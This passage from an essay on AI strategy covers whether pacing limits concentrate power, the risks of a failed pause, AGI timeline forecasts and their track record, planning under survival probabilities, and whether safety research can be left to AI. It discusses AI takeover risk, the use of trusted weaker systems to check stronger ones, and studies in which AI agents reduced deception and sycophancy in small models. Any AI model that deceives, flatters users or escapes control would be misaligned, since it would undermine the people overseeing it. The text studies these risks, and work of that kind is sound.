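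Limits on AI development may also concentrate power. After Amodei's first essay, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of arguing for ending open-source AI and concentrating "enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic," as Berkowitz reported. Dave Karpf makes a more careful version of the argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but thinks the company that is winning should not write the rules. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his proposal.

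Whether a limit favors the leader depends on how it works. A ceiling on capability holds back the leader first and lets others catch up, while a ban on large training runs favors the leader because it stops followers from training models that could compete with existing ones.

The law that Amodei outlined in November addresses some of this criticism. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, let states adopt stricter rules in most areas, and leave companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with the provisions on states and liability but considers even Anthropic's standard of safety badly inadequate, so a law that is fair to competitors could still be too weak.

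Governments might also abuse the power to stop AI development. Whoever controls an off switch for the world's chips could use it against political opponents or poorer countries, and MIRI's threshold is low enough to cover universities and small companies. The AI Futures Project tries to avoid this by spreading AI capability across companies and countries, but that leaves more participants to check. An agreement could require several governments to approve each use of the switch, which would make abuse harder but would also make it harder to stop AI development in an emergency.

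Having no limit would also concentrate power if recursive self-improvement gave one company or state a decisive lead. That is a good reason not to treat an unrestricted race as the neutral choice, but it does not justify a badly designed limit.

### If the pause fails

A pause that collapses could lead to a more dangerous race than the one before it. Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* to stop AI progress and then resume it in a worse position. Chips and new ideas would accumulate during the pause, and developers might use them all at once when it ended. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, for example, there would be four times as many chips after a two-year pause. Companies could then train far larger models before anyone had studied the intermediate ones.

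Lost trust may be harder to regain than a lost lead. If one country accuses another of cheating and neither can prove its case, both may conclude that the next agreement would be worthless. By the end of the Baruch Plan negotiations, both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda, and failed AI negotiations could end the same way.

Pacing avoids some of the accumulation because development never stops completely. But Leicht complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. Opponents accuse its supporters of aims they don't have, and supporters claim benefits it might not deliver. A company can endorse pacing without accepting any particular limit, which may explain how Amodei, Altman and Musk agreed so quickly.

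He still expects governments to try it soon, because rapid progress or further accidents will frighten them. If he is right, the realistic alternative to preparing now is for officials to improvise a limit during a crisis, with no reliable way to check compliance, no agreed condition for ending the limit and perhaps no legal authority for companies to cooperate. Even someone who hopes never to use the tools therefore has a strong reason to support building them.

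The amount of money at stake makes early preparation more important. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, roughly 40% of the US stock market is now tied to expectations about AI. A sudden halt could therefore cause financial losses well beyond the AI companies and create political pressure to end the halt early. Investors would adjust more easily to a gradual limit with published conditions.

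Developers could also test the tools on a small commitment before relying on them. Anthropic's 14-day wait would be a good test, because evaluators working inside the company could check whether it keeps its promise. If they cannot detect a violation with employee-like access and the company's cooperation, they are unlikely to detect one in a rival country.

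## Forecasts of the time left and the research that fits in it

The tools for a joint slowdown are useful only if they are ready before AI becomes too dangerous without them, and much other research has a similar deadline. Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level, usually called timelines, became much shorter during 2026, but they still differ by a decade or more. Someone planning a project has to turn these forecasts into a probability of finishing in time, and decide which research to do now and which to leave for AI systems that may soon do it far more cheaply.

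### What forecasters are predicting

People who give different dates are often predicting different things. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities and expects it within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (24matins, 2026) gives his date as 2028 or perhaps 2029.

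His colleague Shane Legg also uses a lower bar, "minimal AGI". The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes this as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Legg gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. He therefore seems to expect full AGI somewhat later than Hassabis does, even though both mention 2028.

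The AI Futures Project made its latest forecasts in November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which defines a superhuman AI researcher as, roughly, one good enough that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human team in the world without AI. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's researchers, and Ege Erdil, who has long expected slower progress. Patel also interviewed Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, in *Paul Christiano* (2026).

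| Forecaster, all in November 2026 | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
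| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Even odds by 2040 |

Christiano's figure and those of Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

Survey forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, AI researchers gave very different dates for two events that sound nearly the same. They gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, but even odds that all occupations could be fully automated only by 2116. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the definition of AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus is too strict in one way, because it includes robotics, and too lax in another, because it leaves out long projects and new scientific insights. The people who forecast there also seem to be unusually interested in AI.

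A single date from a famous person is hard to use in planning. FutureSearch, which charts how forecasts change over time, notes that most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions, and that those who do seldom update them. Hassabis did shorten his forecast, but he gave two to three years without a probability, so a planner can't tell from it how likely five years would be.

### How one report changed a forecast

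The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made little further change and said they felt somewhat more confident.

The evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

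Different ways of projecting the new figures forward give different dates. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment gives a superhuman researcher in July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures on automation gives late 2027. People's reports of how much AI speeds up their work give mid-2028. The project's full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, has a median of February 2027.

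These methods agree fairly closely, but several rely on the same METR estimate or on information from one company. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3x and 3x. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warn that the modeling may contain errors, though they doubt any would undermine the main conclusion.

Forecasts have moved in both directions. Lifland's median for AI that outperforms top experts was 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 that November. A year later, everyone in the group gave such AI at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028. A plan that works only if the latest forecast is right would be risky.

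### How well the forecasts have done

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts, including Todd's own, with 18 months of results. Superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd thinks someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

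*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, made unusually specific predictions. In it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. The table includes forecasts from both reviews.

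| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| AI researchers: AI solves a famous open mathematics problem around 2054 | September 2026 |
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| *AI 2027*: the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
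| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |

Most of the errors were in the same direction, but they are not independent evidence. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent acceleration would last. It did, so forecasts about mathematics, coding and revenue were all wrong together. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Their record is therefore a good reason to expect test scores to rise sooner than the average forecast, and a weaker reason to expect society to change sooner.

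It is also unclear which forecasters to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts from 2022 on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall. Because those questions covered only three years, the results are weak evidence of who is better at forecasting the 2040s.

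### From a forecast to a survival probability

For a project of known length, the survival probability, q, is the chance that the project is done before the decisive event. Suppose a book needs five years from the first plan until it influences anyone, and its author sees a 20% chance that AI will transform the world before then. Then q is 0.8, and the book's expected value is 80% of what it would otherwise be. The book is still a better choice than a quick project if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good when it arrives in time. If q were one third, it would have to do more than three times as much.

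People's options often differ by more than that, so a fairly high chance of being too late does not always rule out a long project. An author can also do some good before finishing a book by circulating chapters or advising people.

A moderate difference between forecasts can reverse a decision. If the option would end with the intelligence explosion that Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed, a two-year study, which would finish around the end of 2028, has a q of about 0.8 on Erdil's forecast and less than 0.5 on Kokotajlo's. In the worked example with a reckless rival, waiting for the results is better if q exceeds about 0.56, so Erdil should wait and Kokotajlo should act. Patel reports that they nevertheless agreed their probabilities were not hugely different. If losing the option would leave things as they are, q has to exceed only 0.2, and both should wait.

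The hazard rate also changes over time, unlike in the earlier formula. Before the November update, Kokotajlo's published forecast implied a 28% chance that transformative AI would arrive during the current presidential term, 35% for the next and 13% for the one after. If it had not arrived by the end of the current term, the chance of it arriving during the next would therefore be 49%. If it had not arrived by 2033, the chance for the following term would fall to 35%. On a forecast like this, a long project is most at risk in its early and middle years, so it makes sense to plan useful results for each stage instead of saving them all for the end.

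### Which timelines to plan for

A project may achieve more in some futures than in others, so the most likely arrival date is not necessarily the one to plan for. Many people who work on AI risk concentrate on short timelines for this reason. Few people are working on the problem now, a rapid arrival probably makes an AI takeover more likely, and it is easier to plan for a world much like the present one. Supporters also argue that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI takes longer, while a ten-year plan is of little use if AI arrives in two years.

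Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, questions whether this is a general reason for focusing on short timelines. They compare how much good a given effort would do, which they call leverage, in futures where AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They leave aside how likely each date is.

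MacAskill and Taylor accept that the problem is neglected now, but point out that people have longer to build up money, staff and knowledge if AI arrives later. The effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year, and at that rate it would become two to six times as large over the eight years to 2035. This growth may only offset the neglect. Suppose every doubling of total effort does the same amount of good. If the field grows sixfold, an extra dollar does a sixth as much good, but a dollar invested at the same growth rate has become six. A researcher's working week doesn't grow this way, so neglect gives researchers a stronger reason than donors to concentrate on short timelines.

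Donors also have trouble spending money quickly. MacAskill and Taylor doubt that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in time if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, because new organizations need time to hire and train people. If AI develops more slowly, donors may later be able to pay for large amounts of AI research labor under human control.

A higher risk of takeover gives people more leverage because there is more risk to remove, but only if they have time to remove some of it. MacAskill and Taylor think the risk is probably higher on short timelines, partly because developers would have less time to use weaker, trusted systems to check stronger ones. But they note that it could instead be lower, because current models learn from human writing, which may make them easier to align than the systems that replace them.

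Their main addition is that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future would go well without one. Each estimated the chances of avoiding four other failures. The last row is the product of these chances, which gives a rough value for a future without a takeover, on a scale where 1 means a nearly ideal future is certain.

| If there is no AI takeover, the chance of | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
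|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by a tiny group | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80% / 87% / 80% |
| Then avoiding other catastrophes | 97% / 96% / 95% | 99% / 97% / 96% |
| Then giving power to people with good enough values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 20% / 14% |
| Then reflecting and bargaining well | 50% / 55% / 40% | 35% / 42% / 40% |
| Value of the future | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.16 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.042 |

(The note gives Taylor's last figure as 0.14, but her four estimates multiply to 0.16.)

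Taylor and MacAskill both consider the future most valuable if AI research becomes fully automated around 2035. If this happens in 2027 instead, they worry more about a small group seizing power during a sudden advance, and if it happens in 2045, about China leading. To have more leverage on the 2027 timeline than on the 2035 one, someone would need to reduce takeover risk by about 30% more on it, according to Taylor, or about 50% more, according to MacAskill. Both think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well meet that threshold, but that donors probably do not.

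These estimates are sensitive to their inputs. If Taylor had put the chance of reflecting and bargaining well at 50% in 2035, the same as in 2027, the required advantage would have fallen from about 30% to 19%. MacAskill and Taylor say that on another day they might have ranked the 2027 future highest, and they consider the method more important than the numbers.

They tentatively favor timelines of ten years or more for work that aims to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups. That work is wasted if AI takes over, and they think a takeover is less likely on longer timelines. But they are unsure whether the work would achieve more on those timelines. People concerned about AI safety currently have close ties to the leading companies, and may have much less influence if governments take over AI development or the leading projects move to China.

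The probabilities they left aside may decide the question for many people. On MacAskill's figures, the same reduction in risk is worth about 1.5 times as much in the 2035 scenario. Anyone who now considers the 2027 scenario more than 1.5 times as likely should therefore favor it, even if the risk is no easier to reduce there. The note appeared in January 2026, and forecasts like the one from Lifland and colleagues have since made that view more common. Even so, some long-term work cannot wait until the forecasts are more certain. Training a generation of researchers or building a safety community in China may take ten years, so people who want the results by 2036 have to start now.

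### Leaving research to AI

A short timeline can also be a reason to postpone research. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. If AI will soon do safety research much faster than people can, human research today might add very little.

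Suppose a budget would buy ten times as much research in three years, but there is a 40% chance that the decision it is meant to inform will come sooner, too late for the research to help. Spending the money later still buys six times as much research in time for the decision, on average. If each unit of research helps by the same amount, waiting is clearly better.

Research usually has diminishing returns, because the first studies answer the easiest or most important questions. If the value of research is proportional to the square root of its amount, ten times as much research is worth about 3.2 times as much, and postponing all spending is worth 1.9 times as much on average as spending everything now. Spending a fifth of the budget now and the rest later gives the same average, to two decimal places. It also provides 45% of the value of the full present-day program if the decision comes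 early, when postponing everything would provide nothing. A planner can therefore avoid the risk of having no answer with almost no loss of average value. Spending everything now would be better than postponing everything if ten times as much research were worth less than about 1.7 times as much.

Some work also has to be done in sequence. A study of how people's trust in AI changes over a year takes a year, however many AI researchers analyze it. If half the time a project needs cannot be shortened and AI does the rest ten times as fast, the whole project runs only 1.8 times as fast. After allowing for the 40% chance of being too late, postponing the project is barely better than starting now, and starting now is better if more than about 56% of the time cannot be shortened.

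The 40% may also be too low, because AI that makes research easier could make the decision come sooner. Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher and AI that can do all white-collar work may both arrive during 2027. If so, any safety research left for the AI researcher would have to be finished within months, while companies were using the same systems to build their successors. A deliberate slowdown at that stage would make postponing research much safer.

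### Questions that cannot be left for later

Some researchers who study AI strategy assume by default that questions about the later stages of AI development can wait, then look for exceptions. They reason that people now have far more questions than they can answer, and that research capacity might grow a hundredfold in about five years, though this could take anywhere from 18 months to 15 years. They conclude that present work should mainly inform decisions people must make before then.

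| Subject | Can probably wait | Needs attention now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker systems, and which functions of the law AI will disrupt |
| AI safety | Aligning systems far beyond human ability | Making early systems reliable enough to trust with research |
| Concentration of power | Preventing coups that would require very powerful AI | Finding which checks on power will fail first |
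| AI welfare | Exactly how companies should respond to each kind of statement an AI makes about itself | When AI systems might matter morally, and which early choices would be hard to reverse |

A distant question may still need early work if the answer takes a long time to reach or depends on a coalition that takes years to build. Concepts and tests that AI researchers will need later may also be worth developing early. A quick first attempt at a question that seems safe to leave gives some protection in case the help comes late, much like spending a fifth of the budget now.

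This way of sorting questions assumes that AI becomes good at research well before it becomes uncontrollable. If the two happen close together, many entries in the middle column belong in the right-hand one. The sorting also assumes that AI will be good at the kind of research people leave to it, which depends on how well people can check the results.

### AI as a safety researcher and as a judge

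In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents work as alignment researchers on small open models. The agents were asked to reduce ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They reduced all ten, and their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

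This is good evidence that people can already leave some safety research to AI. But each agent could tell whether a method worked, because someone had already defined the failure and found a way to measure it. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether a superintelligent system would remain safe once it could escape human control. Also, a method that works on a small model may fail on a much larger one.

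AI has been much less successful at choosing which research to do. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals that experts had labeled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

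With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60%. The best model's result is therefore hard to distinguish from guessing, and the lower scores in November do not show that newer models are worse judges. The gap between the models and people is too large to explain by chance. People also disagreed with the labels almost a quarter of the time, so a model that disagrees with the experts is not always wrong.

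If AI is poor at judging proposals, people must keep doing it, which limits how much AI can speed up research as a whole. Suppose judgment takes a fifth of the time and AI does everything else ten times as fast. The research then runs about 3.6 times as fast, and postponing it yields about 2.1 times as much on average, instead of six. That may still justify postponing much of the research, but not the work of deciding what to measure. AI agents have done well at reducing failures that people know how to measure, so finding a way to measure a new one is among the more useful things a human researcher can do before better AI arrives.
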